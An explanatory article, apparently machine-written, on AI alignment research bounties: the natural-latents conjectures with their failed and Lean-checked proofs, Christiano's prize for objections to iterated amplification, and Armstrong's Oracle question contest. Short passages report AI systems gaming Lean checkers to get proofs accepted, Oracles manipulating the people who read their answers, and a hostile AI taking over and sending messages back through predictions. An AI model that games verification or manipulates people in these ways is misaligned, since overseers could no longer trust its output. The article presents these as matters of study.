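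Kosoy and Appel now work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), as does Vinayak Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the 2026 paper. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised none. The group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, eight times the prize. The first risk Kosoy listed was that the group might not find a suitable person. Its main research areas still included how agents can avoid traps.

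## The natural latents bounties: the conjectures and what would settle them

Unlike the ALTER prize, John Wentworth and David Lorell's two 2025 bounties each asked for a single theorem, and a solver needed little more than probability theory. In a comment on *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, the second announcement, one reader gave this as a reason to try, and also thought that fewer than ten people had worked on the problem, none of them for very long.

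### When two agents can share a concept

Two agents, Alice and Bob, can make exactly the same predictions about the same observations and still explain them with completely different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when Alice can be certain that, whatever latents Bob uses, hers depend only on his and random noise. Bob might be a person from another culture, an AI system, or a physicist with a theory nobody has thought of yet. In practice, concepts carry over surprisingly well between minds. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out its likely meanings before they heard it. But this doesn't guarantee that concepts will carry over to a new kind of mind.

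The left and right halves of the air in a sealed room have the same temperature. Once Alice knows it, she can learn almost nothing about the molecules on the right from the exact state of those on the left. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latents also account for everything the two halves have in common. Alice can measure the temperature in either half, so it is part of what the halves have in common, and Bob's latents must contain it.

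The guarantee also works only for natural latents. Bob's latent might simply be a complete description of the left half. This accounts for the dependence between the halves, because someone who already knows the left half can learn nothing more from it. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, she must be able to estimate her latent from the left half alone. Bob might instead describe only the right half, so she must be able to estimate it from that half too.

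All this assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. According to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, two agents can make very similar predictions and still have natural latents that contain quite different information.

### Entropy, mutual information and the two definitions

The entropy of a variable, *H*(*X*), is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. It equals the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over all the variable's values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 10% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to predict. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that *X* still has, on average, for someone who knows *Y*.

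Mutual information, *I*(*X*;*Y*), is *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*), the number of bits about *X* that someone gains by learning *Y*. *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) is the average gain for someone who already knows Λ.

A latent Λ is a stochastic natural latent for *X* and *Y*, with error ε, if it meets three conditions:

- *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) ≤ ε. Once someone knows Λ, *X* and *Y* tell them almost nothing about each other.
- *I*(Λ;*X*|*Y*) ≤ ε. For someone who knows *Y*, *X* adds almost nothing about Λ.
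- *I*(Λ;*Y*|*X*) ≤ ε. For someone who knows *X*, *Y* adds almost nothing about Λ.

A deterministic natural latent must meet the first condition, and also *H*(Λ|*X*) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ|*Y*) ≤ ε, which means that *X* and *Y* must each almost determine Λ on their own. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because learning the second variable can't provide more information about Λ than was missing given the first.

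Wentworth and Lorell wrote the stochastic conditions as distances between probability distributions. A reader of the second announcement worked out that these distances could be written more briefly as mutual information, and shared the derivation to help other solvers.

The biased die shows how much the two definitions can differ. Let *X* be 1,000 rolls, *Y* another 1,000 rolls of the same die, and Λ the exact loading. Someone who has seen *Y* can use *X* to reduce the typical error of their estimates by a factor of √2. This adds about half a bit of information for each of the five numbers that describe the loading, or 2.5 bits in all, and the total stays about the same if both batches are larger. But no number of rolls will reveal the hundredth decimal place of the loading. If Λ includes every decimal place, *H*(Λ|*X*) is infinite.

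Rounding the die's bias would solve this. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* treats the bias "to reasonable precision" as a deterministic latent. The paper explains that such latents are convenient because, if a variable has two deterministic natural latents, each almost completely determines the other. Two stochastic ones may contain different random noise, such as the results of unrelated coin tosses.

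### The conjecture of April 2025

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error roughly ε. The error must stay close to ε because some deterministic latent always exists if the error can be arbitrarily large.

The bound also had to hold for both small and large errors, and it normally had to shrink to zero as ε did. A solution only had to be as rigorous as the sponsors' own posts, so a formal proof wasn't necessary.

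A proof would have shown that Alice and Bob could translate their concepts with an ordinary dictionary in which each entry has one meaning. The March 2025 version of the paper allows Alice's latent to depend on Bob's with some added randomness. Wentworth and Lorell later announced a proof, which failed. In the version of 4 September, two weeks after that announcement, they ask when one agent's latents are just a function of the other's.

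### The proof when there is no error

The conjecture is easy to prove when ε is zero. Suppose a dealer with two packs of cards picks red or black, then deals Alice a card of that colour from one pack and Bob a card of that colour from the other. In a table with a row for each card Alice might hold and a column for each card Bob might hold, the combinations that can occur form two separate blocks, one red and one black.

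The colour is a deterministic natural latent. Each player can read it off their own card, and someone who knows the colour learns nothing more about Bob's card by seeing Alice's. The colour plus an unrelated coin toss is also a natural latent, but only a stochastic one, because neither player can work out the toss from their card.

Every exact natural latent comes from blocks like these. If Λ has no error, then once Alice has seen her own card, Bob's card can't change her beliefs about Λ, and the same is true for Bob with the cards swapped. So in any shaded cell, the two players have the same beliefs about Λ. Alice has the same card in every shaded cell of a row, so those cells all lead to the same beliefs. The same is true of columns, where Bob's card stays the same. Two shaded cells are in the same block if you can get from one to the other by moving along rows and columns, stopping only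 on shaded cells. Beliefs about Λ are therefore the same throughout a block.

The label of the block is the deterministic latent. Each row or column belongs to only one block, so *X* alone or *Y* alone determines the label. *X* and *Y* must also be independent within a block. By assumption, they are independent given Λ. They remain independent given both Λ and the label, because the label only limits *X* to certain rows and *Y* to certain columns. All cells in a block lead to the same beliefs about Λ, so once the label is known, Λ gives no further information about which cell occurred. *X* and *Y* are therefore independent given the label alone.

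### Why small errors break the proof

Now suppose that once in a thousand deals the dealer mistakenly gives the players cards of different colours. Every combination of cards is then possible, so the whole table is one block, and its label is always the same and carries no information. The colour of Alice's card is still an excellent latent, with a total error of 0.011 bits, but the proof no longer produces it. A solver needs a rule for ignoring rare combinations that works for every distribution.

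Sometimes there is no clear line between rare and common. One reader imagined 32 coins with biases spread evenly from never landing heads to always landing heads. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it in two batches of 200. Neighbouring coins differ by 3.2 percentage points, but an estimate from 200 tosses of a fair coin is typically off by 3.5 points, so neighbours near the middle are hard to tell apart. The reader suggested recording only whether the coin came from the top or bottom half of the range. Either batch usually makes this clear, but the sponsors replied that knowing the half still leaves the two batches far from independent. Finer categories reduce the dependence but are harder to identify from the tosses. A proof would have to show that some level of detail is always good enough in both respects.

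The simplest example of this conflict has two fair bits, *X* and *Y*, which disagree 10% of the time. Given either bit, the other has 0.469 bits of entropy, so their mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

| Latent | Total stochastic error | Total deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| A copy of *X* | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| A third bit that sometimes differs from both | 0.271 | 1.028 |

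A constant is perfectly predictable but explains none of the dependence between the bits. A copy of *X* explains all of it, but someone who knows only *Y* still lacks 0.469 bits of information about that copy.

No non-constant latent calculated from the two bits has a lower total deterministic error than the copy. The four possible pairs form the corners of a square, with neighbouring corners differing in one bit. Such a latent must change its value along at least two sides, because going all the way round the square brings it back to its starting value. Along each side, one bit stays fixed at 0 or at 1. It has that value half the time, and the other bit then has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so each change adds half of 0.469 bits to the total error. The total is therefore at least 0.469 bits, which is the copy's error.

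The third bit in the table has a lower stochastic error. All three bits agree 85% of the time, and each differs from the other two 5% of the time, so any two of them disagree 10% of the time. The bits are interchangeable, so all three stochastic errors are about 0.090 bits. But the third bit is a poor deterministic latent, because knowing either *X* or *Y* alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

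In this example, the best deterministic latent has about 1.7 times the total error of the noisy one. The conjecture requires a single limit on this ratio that holds for all pairs of variables. The bounty limited the largest of the three errors rather than their total, but switching between these measures changes the ratio by at most a factor of three.

### What readers tried

One reader proposed a possible counterexample that used almost the same pair of bits. The reader built the two bits from three others, and they disagreed slightly more than 10% of the time. The reader tried seven deterministic latents, and each had a largest error more than five times that of the noisy latent. Someone else then tried a latent that records only whether both bits are 1, which reduced the ratio to about 2.5. A random search found other examples where the ratio was above five even with this latent included.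 But the search covered only a short list of latents, so a better one might exist.

Others looked for a proof. One planned to group values of Λ that lead to nearly the same predictions about *X* and *Y*, and ignore the differences within each group, but found this too much work to finish. The same person also gave the problem to Google's Gemini, which couldn't produce a proof either.

Another reader wanted to build the latent directly from *X* and *Y*. The sponsors advised against this because they expected impossible combinations to make the errors infinite. After a reader questioned their reasoning, they later agreed that they had been wrong and that this was probably the right approach. Lorell's 2026 theorem is about a latent of this kind. A comment in the same discussion, which tagged Alfred Harwood and David Johnston, gave an inequality for limiting the damage from rounding.

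### The second bounty

By 10 May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell had offered another $500 for a more ambitious theorem, which was meant to apply to any two variables. The first conjecture applies only where a natural latent exists.

It concerns "redunds", which are variables Γ that meet the last two conditions for a stochastic natural latent, so that *I*(Γ;*X*|*Y*) and *I*(Γ;*Y*|*X*) are both at most ε. A redund doesn't have to account for all the dependence between *X* and *Y*. If *X* and *Y* are the two halves of a photograph of a bicycle, the colour of the frame is approximately a redund because either half is enough to identify it, though the halves have much else in common.

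A maximal redund Ω has to meet three requirements, each with some small error:

- Ω is itself a redund.
- For someone who knows Ω, no other redund reveals anything more about *X* and *Y*, so *I*(*X*,*Y*;Γ|Ω) is small for every Γ.
- *X* and *Y* together almost determine Ω, so *H*(Ω|*X*,*Y*) is small.

The sponsors wanted a proof that such an Ω always exists, ideally with errors no more than two or three times ε, though they might accept looser bounds. To encourage people to share partial results, they said they might divide the money according to contribution if the final proof relied on major intermediate steps that people had posted. They might also pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out any similar theorem.

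With no errors, the block label is again the answer. Beliefs about any exact redund are the same throughout a block, so the redund gives no further information about *X* and *Y* once the label is known. One reader suggested combining all the redunds into a single variable, but was only about 30% confident that this would work. The sponsors called it the right place to start, but said it would need changing in the approximate case because the combined variable could have far more entropy than any single redund.

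### Two counterexamples

Another reader found that bundling leads to a much worse problem. This reader had first suggested testing the conjecture on a computer, then posted a sketch of a possible counterexample. The reader was probably Thane Ruthenis, an AI Alignment Awards winner, whose *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (September 2025) links to the bounty and discusses the same difficulty in defining shared information.

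The sketch relies on information that two variables share only imperfectly. Suppose *X* and *Y* are strings of *n* fair bits, and each bit of *Y* has a 0.1% chance of differing from the matching bit of *X*. The first bit of *X* is a redund with an error of 0.0114 bits, the uncertainty that remains about it once *Y* is known. The same is true of every other bit of *X*, so a maximal redund must contain nearly all of them. The errors add up, so for strings of 1,000 bits the obvious candidate, the whole of *X*, has an error of 11.4 bits, a thousand times that of each single-bit redund.

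The sketch was not a full proof, as its author admitted, because a better-chosen variable might keep most of the shared information and discard the rest. The block argument rules this out. Each pair of matching bits is independent of the others, so Ω's errors as a redund for the whole strings are at least as large as the sum of its errors for the separate pairs. If the total must stay below a fixed bound, then in a long enough string some pair's errors must be extremely close to zero. All four combinations of a noisy pair are possible, so they form a single block. A redund with no error would therefore contain no information about that pair, and one with almost no error contains almost none.

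Someone who knows Ω is therefore missing almost a full bit about the first member of that pair, even though that member is a redund that Ω was supposed to cover. The bounty required an error of only a few hundredths of a bit. If the bits disagree less often, a longer string gives the same result. So no bound on the error that depends only on ε and shrinks to zero with it can hold for all pairs of variables.

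Grisha Pochuev later posted a different counterexample, with a proof. *X* is a string of *n* random bits, and *Y* is completely blank with probability ε and otherwise an exact copy of *X*. Each bit of *X* is a redund with error ε. If Ω contains the whole string, someone who sees a blank *Y* is missing all *n* bits, so the error is *n*ε. Ω could instead go blank whenever *Y* does, but someone who sees only *X* can't tell when that happens. The error is then about 11 times ε if ε is one in a thousand, and about 21 times ε if it is one in a million. As ε shrinks, the error eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of ε.

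Pochuev's proof rules out the small multiples that Wentworth and Lorell wanted, but this example alone would still allow slightly looser limits. The noisy strings rule those out too.

The second conjecture is therefore false as stated. Pochuev asked the sponsors how they would assess the argument under their terms for counterexamples, and they have not announced a payment. A revised conjecture might still be true. The sketch's author suggested judging a redund by the proportion of its information that *X* and *Y* share, instead of by the number of unshared bits. The whole of *X* would then do as well as a single bit, because the proportion is the same. Another suggestion was to consider only variables with a sparse, layered structure, on the assumption that most things in the real world have one.

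The noisy strings do not refute the first conjecture. Any latent for them has errors that grow with the strings' length, so they have no natural latent with a small fixed error, and without one the conjecture does not imply that a deterministic natural latent exists.

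## How the natural latents conjecture was wrongly, then correctly, proved

### The proof of August 2025

John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one of similar quality. Four months later, on 22 August 2025, they closed the bounty and announced that they had proved it themselves. In their proof, the deterministic latent's error was at most nine times that of the stochastic one.

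A reader's example in the discussion under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates the argument. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether the person in the room has goose pimples. It explains why the two go together, and you can learn roughly as much about it from either one as from both. But nobody can tell the exact temperature from a mirror, so the temperature is only a stochastic latent.

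Wentworth and Lorell began by "resampling" the latent, which here means looking at the mirror and picking a new temperature at random, in proportion to how likely each temperature is given what the mirror looks like. The new temperature depends only on the mirror, so someone who has seen the mirror can learn nothing more about the new temperature from goose pimples. This makes one of the latent's three errors exactly zero. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown that the other two grow at most ninefold.

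They then imagined improving the resampled latent until nobody could reduce one of its errors without increasing another. If two values of such a latent can both occur with the same state of the mirror, they imply exactly the same probabilities for the mirror, so merging them increases none of the errors. After the merging, each state of the mirror can occur with only one value, so the latent is deterministic. In the bathroom, it would probably record only whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

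Readers congratulated them, and for nearly two months nobody pointed out a mistake.

### The false step

The mistake was in the resampling step, which Wentworth and Lorell had covered in an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The errors of a latent are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure the average penalty for making predictions with one probability distribution when another is true. KL divergences are hard to work with because they don't add up like distances. The divergences from A to B and from B to C can both be small while the divergence from A to C is huge.

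For two very similar distributions, though, the KL divergence is nearly proportional to the square of an ordinary distance. Wentworth and Lorell thought they could always reduce the problem to this case by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. If the latent is kept one time in a thousand, all its errors shrink to a thousandth of their size, and their ratios stay the same. Three steps of length √ε then lead to the resampled latent, so the total distance is at most 3√ε and the error, which scales as its square, is at most 9ε.

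But the approximation works only if the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for an event is close to 1, and the blanks make all the probabilities smaller without changing that ratio. Suppose one distribution gives an event a small probability *z* and the other gives it *z*/1,000,000. In natural units, the KL divergence is about 12.8*z* and the approximation is about 2.0*z*. Both approach zero as *z* does, but the KL divergence is always about 6.4 times the approximation.

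Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had checked the proof and were confident of every step. They ran a numerical search only to try to lower the proof's factor of nine, but found a case where the error grew more than tenfold. One of them spent a day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to numerical error. Gillen reported the counterexample and the faulty step in mid-October, and with Lorell's help he and Harwood soon found examples in which the ratio grew without limit.

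A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Alice and Bob each hold a card. Half the time both cards are red, and otherwise both are black, except that once in a million deals Alice has black and Bob has red. A bell rings 1% of the time when Alice has red and never when she has black. If you know Alice's card, seeing Bob's doesn't help you predict the bell, and if you know Bob's, seeing Alice's helps very little.

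Resampling the bell from Bob's card makes it ring about 1% of the time whenever Bob has red. Someone who knows only that Alice has black then expects a ring once in 50 million deals, but learning that Bob has red raises the chance to 1%. Bob's card now adds about 13 times as much information as the larger of the two original errors. If the mismatch happens once in a trillion deals, the factor is about 27, and it keeps growing as the mismatch gets rarer. The theorem assumed that every combination was possible, but giving the impossible ones a tiny probability hardly changes these figures.

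The bell is not a natural latent, because it doesn't explain why the cards usually match, but the false theorem didn't require a latent to explain that. One of Harwood and Gillen's early examples exceeded the limit of nine even when they took into account how well the latent explained the dependence.

### What depended on it

By then Wentworth and Lorell had already published the deterministic version of their main paper. In the accompanying post of 4 September 2025, they called the earlier version "mediocre". They later added a note that the proof had a fatal flaw.

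The theorems in the paper survived because none of them used the resampling step. The main one is about a latent Λ that accounts for nearly all the dependence between *X* and *Y*, and a variable Γ that *X* and *Y* each nearly determine. It limits how uncertain someone who knows Λ can be about Γ:

*H*(Γ|Λ) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) + *H*(Γ|*X*) + *H*(Γ|*Y*).

To see why, suppose you know Λ and then learn *X*. Your remaining uncertainty about Γ is at most *H*(Γ|*X*). You can't learn more about Γ from *X* than you learn about *Y* and Γ together, which is at most *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) + *H*(Γ|*Y*).

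Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then tosses it 1,000 more times. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her note. The other two terms are zero, so knowing the exact bias also leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the note.

Without the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell could no longer be sure that deterministic latents were general enough. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, so they had planned to search for those and then compute the deterministic ones. Now they had no guarantee that the deterministic ones existed.

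Lorell partly fixed the problem on 31 October with *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. No probability can be more than twice the average, so an event that is a million times likelier under one distribution can't make the divergence enormous. The square root of the divergence also behaves like an ordinary distance, so Lorell could use exact geometric arguments. He proved that each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

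To use this result, he and Wentworth would have had to change how they measured errors throughout their theory, and they had no independent reason to think the new measure was right. With some help from a language model, they also proved a related result for KL divergences, but they couldn't rebuild the proof on it as they had hoped.

### The search for a counterexample

The conjecture itself could still be true, and Harwood and Gillen spent the next few months trying to prove or refute it. Three deterministic latents are always available: a constant, a copy of *X* and a copy of *Y*. Their errors are *I*(*X*;*Y*), *H*(*X*|*Y*) and *H*(*Y*|*X*), so the best deterministic latent never does worse than the smallest of these. Harwood reported that for one family of paired bits, the best deterministic latent a computer could find was hardly any better than the best of these three. Its total error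 never seemed to be more than twice that of the best stochastic latent.

The hardest pairs are too different for a copy to work well and too similar for a constant. With two fair bits, the copy and the constant do equally well when the bits disagree 11% of the time, each with a total error of 0.50 bits. A noisy third bit, like the one in the previous section's table, has a total error of 0.277 bits, so the ratio is 1.81. The worst ratio Harwood and Gillen found for any pair of bits was about 1.82. For three-valued variables, where their program often got stuck, most of the worst cases were around 1.79.

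They came close to proving that 1.82 is the limit for two fair bits. They showed that no small change could improve their best stochastic latent, but they didn't rule out that a completely different one could beat it.

For the general case, they hoped to show that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of the three simple ones. A reader pointed out a counterexample, in which two strings of 200 random bits have the same first 100 bits and are otherwise unrelated. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but a constant or a copy of either string has an error of 100 bits.

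When Harwood and Gillen published their results in January 2026, they thought an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in the next year or two, and it was solved seven months later.

### The Lean proof of August 2026

Lorell announced a proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of trying out ways to get language models to write proofs in Lean. He proved that there is a number *C* such that, for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, some function Γ of *X* and *Y* satisfies

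*I*(*X*;*Y*|Γ) + *H*(Γ|*X*) + *H*(Γ|*Y*) ≤ *C* × [*I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) + *I*(Λ;*X*|*Y*) + *I*(Λ;*Y*|*X*)]

for every latent Λ. The proof works with *C* = 1,771. In the bounty's terms, which limited the largest error and asked for about 2ε or 3ε, this gives 3 × 1,771 × ε, or 5,313ε.

Other people had tried the same approach. One had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Fable while doing other work, which produced a claimed proof of a similar result with a large constant. The person spent another week trying to formalize it in Lean, but gave up after a long series of flaws and fixes.

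Once Lorell's files were public, the constant fell quickly. A reader used Fable to reduce it to 698, and a later contribution brought it to 96. Lorell suspected that the true value was about 1.838, which kept turning up in his tests and was close to Harwood and Gillen's 1.82. Another reader then posted a lower bound of about 1.948, which showed that the earlier searches had missed the worst cases. Nobody seems to have announced a constant below 96 or a human-readable proof.

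The size of the constant *C* matters. In the previous section's loaded die example, with two batches of 1,000 rolls, the exact loading has a total stochastic error of about 5 bits. With *C* = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 480 bits. But if every loading is equally likely beforehand, the two batches share only about 15 bits of information, so a latent that never varies has an error of about 15 bits, even though it contains no information about the die. For the theorem to guarantee a smaller error than that, *C* would have to be below about 3, or each batch would need roughly 10⁵⁹ rolls.

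### What the checking established

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. AI systems sometimes exploit loopholes to get a proof accepted, and Lean itself had a fault that could have let it accept a false proof.

Lorell's proof passed a checker that is harder to fool than Lean's usual one. The reader who ran the check had independently written the conjecture in Lean, and so didn't have to trust any AI output. Someone else had two AI models look for exploits, and they reported none. This is weaker evidence because, as another reader pointed out, a model that reads AI-written text may pick up the tendencies of the model that wrote it, including a willingness to cheat.

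Computer checking can also mislead people about a proof written in ordinary language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI system can change a written proof's meaning when translating it into Lean, so the computer approves a different argument. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Lorell's proof has no written version, so only its statement has to match what people meant.

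Even a theorem's statement can be easy to get wrong. One reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of variables, then checked the definitions and approved them. The reader later noticed that the theorem covered only latents that can be estimated from all the variables but one, although the plan was to cover latents that can be estimated from any single variable. A later version covers both. When the constant fell to 698, a reader's AI system found that the main theorem in the files still used 1,771.

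### A stronger version that fails

Because Lorell's theorem is about total error, it lets the deterministic latent Γ explain the dependence between *X* and *Y* less well than Λ does if Γ's other errors are small enough. One reader wanted a version in which Γ explains the dependence at least as well as Λ, so that *I*(*X*;*Y*|Γ) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ), and Γ's other errors are at most a fixed multiple of Λ's.

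This version is false. Another reader posted a counterexample by Claude Opus 5, while admitting that the mathematics was beyond them. It uses two fair bits, *X* and *Y*, which we can again let disagree 10% of the time. Λ is a copy of *X* in a random 1% of cases and blank in the rest. *X* and *Y* share 0.531 bits of information, so *I*(*X*;*Y*|Λ) is 99% of that, or 0.526 bits. Λ's other errors are 0.0047 bits and zero.

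A constant leaves 0.531 bits unexplained, so it slightly exceeds the cap. The previous section's argument about the corners of a square shows that any other deterministic latent has errors of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times Λ's 0.0047 bits. If Λ copies *X* in only one case in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as copying becomes rarer.

A stochastic latent can mix a copy and a constant in any proportion, but a deterministic latent must be either a copy or a constant. Lorell's theorem still holds because it adds the errors together. The totals are nearly equal, at about 0.530 bits for Λ and 0.531 bits for the constant. The reader who had proposed the stronger version agreed that it was false and started work on a weaker one.

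### What an unexplained proof is worth

For some purposes, nobody needs to understand a proof. Langley (2026), writing about software in *We have proof automation now*, argues that once a statement is right, in theory only the existence of its proof matters. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took engineers about ten times as long as designing and writing it. If AI can do that work, it hardly matters that people can't follow the proofs.

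Wentworth and Lorell benefit in the same way, but only partly. They can again say that deterministic latents exist wherever stochastic ones do, though with a much larger loss of accuracy than they had hoped for. But they also wanted to learn something from the proof. When they announced the failed proof, they were pleased that it had brought new insights about natural latents. Lorell described the prose version of the new proof as "not suitable for even impolite human company". The new proof also gives no practical way to find Γ, since trying every possible function is infeasible for all but the smallest variables.

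One reader asked why such a simple statement needed such an awkward proof, and suggested that mathematicians might be missing a concept that would shorten it, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell didn't know, and hoped a simpler proof would help answer the question. Another reader expected to learn much more from a proof with nearly the best possible constant, because if the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably misses the reason it is 2. A third reader, who had tried hard to get the result from Fable, promised to spend as long as it took to understand a proof with a small constant.

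### What is left for a $500 bounty

Nobody appears to have received the $500. After the 2025 proof failed, Wentworth and Lorell, who had offered the bounty, added "Nope, nevermind" to the notice closing it, but didn't say whether the money was available again. One of them later found a correct proof.

At the rate of $10,000 a month used earlier, Lorell's month of work cost 20 times the $500 bounty, though he also spent that month learning to use the models. Some outsiders had much lower costs. One had been running AI models on the conjecture to use up a weekly allowance before it reset. For someone in that position, $500 is a good reward for very little work.

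But the sponsor can use the same models. The test on hard Erdős problems had a limit of $300 per attempt, so $500 would pay for one full attempt. A bounty can still draw on other people's unused computing power and their skill with the models. Offering one makes most sense for a sponsor who has already tried to solve the problem and failed.

Writing the false 2025 proof in Lean would have exposed the flawed resampling step, though formalizing a proof took much more work then. A computer can also verify a constant, so a sponsor could pay for each reduction. People lowered the constant from 1,771 to 96 without a prize, and one reader opened a prediction market on how low it would go by the end of September.

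Wentworth and Lorell might now get more for $500 by offering it for a proof they can understand. But a computer can't check whether they can understand a proof, so they would have to judge the entries themselves.

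## Bounties for objections, test questions and algorithms

### Christiano's prize for objections

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who was already funding the AI Alignment Prize, offered at least $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment was doomed. He wrote in *Prize for probable problems* (Christiano, 2018) that many people favoured that approach or a similar one, so learning about any fatal flaw early would be extremely valuable. Wentworth and Lorell, by contrast, offered nothing for finding a mistake in their own argument.

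In the approach, called "iterated amplification", a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and giving those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a faster assistant to give the answers that the person and the copies would give together. The person repeats the process with the better assistant. Christiano hoped that if the first assistant was corrigible, its successors would be too.

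People entered by posting a link no later than 20 April, and older work counted. Christiano would pick one to three favourites and didn't promise that his decisions would be defensible. He already knew of plenty of possible problems, so he wanted arguments that a problem had no solution. Ideally, an entrant would go through the natural ways to fix a problem and show why they all failed. When a reader asked whether this required a mathematical proof, Christiano said a proof probably wouldn't convince him on its own, because there were too many ways to turn the informal problem into a formal one.

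Wei Dai won $5,000 for arguing that corrigibility is difficult to learn in small pieces. Splitting up questions is partly a safety measure, because it is hard to manipulate someone who sees only a small part of a message. But Christiano had acknowledged that some important kinds of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split up safely. Another reader gave the example of creative insight. People often can't say how an idea came to them, so they can't divide the process into steps.

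Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to the same safety measure. He argued that even if nobody can manipulate a single copy, the copies together may be able to run any program, including one an attacker has hidden in the question. Computer systems acquire this ability very easily. For example, hackers who can't add code to software can often build the program they want from fragments already in it. Langlois also passed on a point from William Saunders that splitting up a malicious input could make it harder to detect, because each copy sees so little of it.

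Langlois's comment also objected that amplification did nothing for alignment that a more direct design couldn't do. Another reader thought this second objection was partly a misunderstanding, and Christiano paid only for the first. The last $2,000 went to a reader called William_S for clearly explaining a design constraint that makes the scheme look less promising. Christiano described it as a clarification, not a new observation.

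A judge of the AI Alignment Prize posted an objection without competing for the money. The judge argued that alignment matters most in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round of training might result in a loss of alignment without anyone noticing. Christiano replied that he mainly cared whether the agent stayed corrigible in such situations. He thought corrigibility was probably easy enough to learn, but was less confident that training could prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar conditions.

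Christiano said the process had helped clarify his thinking and had shown him where to explain his research better, but he did not announce any change to his approach with the results. A reader's comment from before the prize had affected him more, forcing him to lower his goals for protecting the system against malicious inputs.

### Armstrong's contest for questions

In *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), Stuart Armstrong, whose posts on human values had won $3,000 in the AI Alignment Prize, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an "Oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. An Oracle can still be unsafe because its answers can manipulate the people who read them, so Armstrong asked for questions that would get useful work out of two safer designs.

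The first design was a counterfactual Oracle. A device sometimes erases its answer before anyone reads it, and the Oracle can earn a reward only when this happens, so it would gain nothing by manipulating readers. The second was a low-bandwidth Oracle, which picks its answer from a short list and so has little opportunity to manipulate readers. Both would work on one short task at a time and have no reason to plan beyond it.

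These limits make it hard to ask anything useful. Armstrong gave the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder could ask the low-bandwidth Oracle to name a team. The funder would then pick a second team at random and reward the Oracle if its team had done better after a year. Some entrants missed the restrictions. One sent in several open questions for the low-bandwidth Oracle, such as which global risk people neglect, without the list of possible answers it needs.

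Wei Dai suggested asking the counterfactual Oracle to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum during some future period. If the device erased the prediction, people would wait for the real posts and reward the Oracle according to how closely its prediction matched them. Otherwise they could read the predicted posts immediately and skip the work of writing them. A reader asked what would happen if another AI system had written some of the future posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead.

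Another entrant proposed asking the Oracle to predict the message that people would want to send back to themselves after a week, but later rejected the idea. If a hostile AI system took over during a week when the device had erased the answer, that system would write the message, and an Oracle whose only goal was accurate prediction would deliver it to people in the present. A chain of such predictions could bring back messages from decades ahead. The entrant concluded that nobody should use Oracles that give long answers, but Wei Dai thought this was too sweeping. The discussion produced a rule to break such chains. Whenever the device erased a prediction, people would stop using Oracles for the number of days that prediction covered.

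Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, more than nine months after the deadline, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (Armstrong, 2020). He thought the best questions for the counterfactual Oracle were about what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves, and he gave Wei Dai the $350 prize for that type of Oracle. Another $350 was for the low-bandwidth Oracle, and he divided the remaining $300 among several people.

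Christiano received $50 of that for criticising an entry that used an Oracle to carry out iterated amplification. Armstrong said the criticism had improved his understanding of both Christiano's approach and his own. Wei Dai had proposed paying for criticism in the discussion under Armstrong's reminder, *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, to give people a reason to point out flaws the organiser might miss.

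### Two questions about matrices

*Prizes for matrix completion problems*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in May 2023, offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions that didn't mention AI. ARC, which Christiano founded, had already run the much larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

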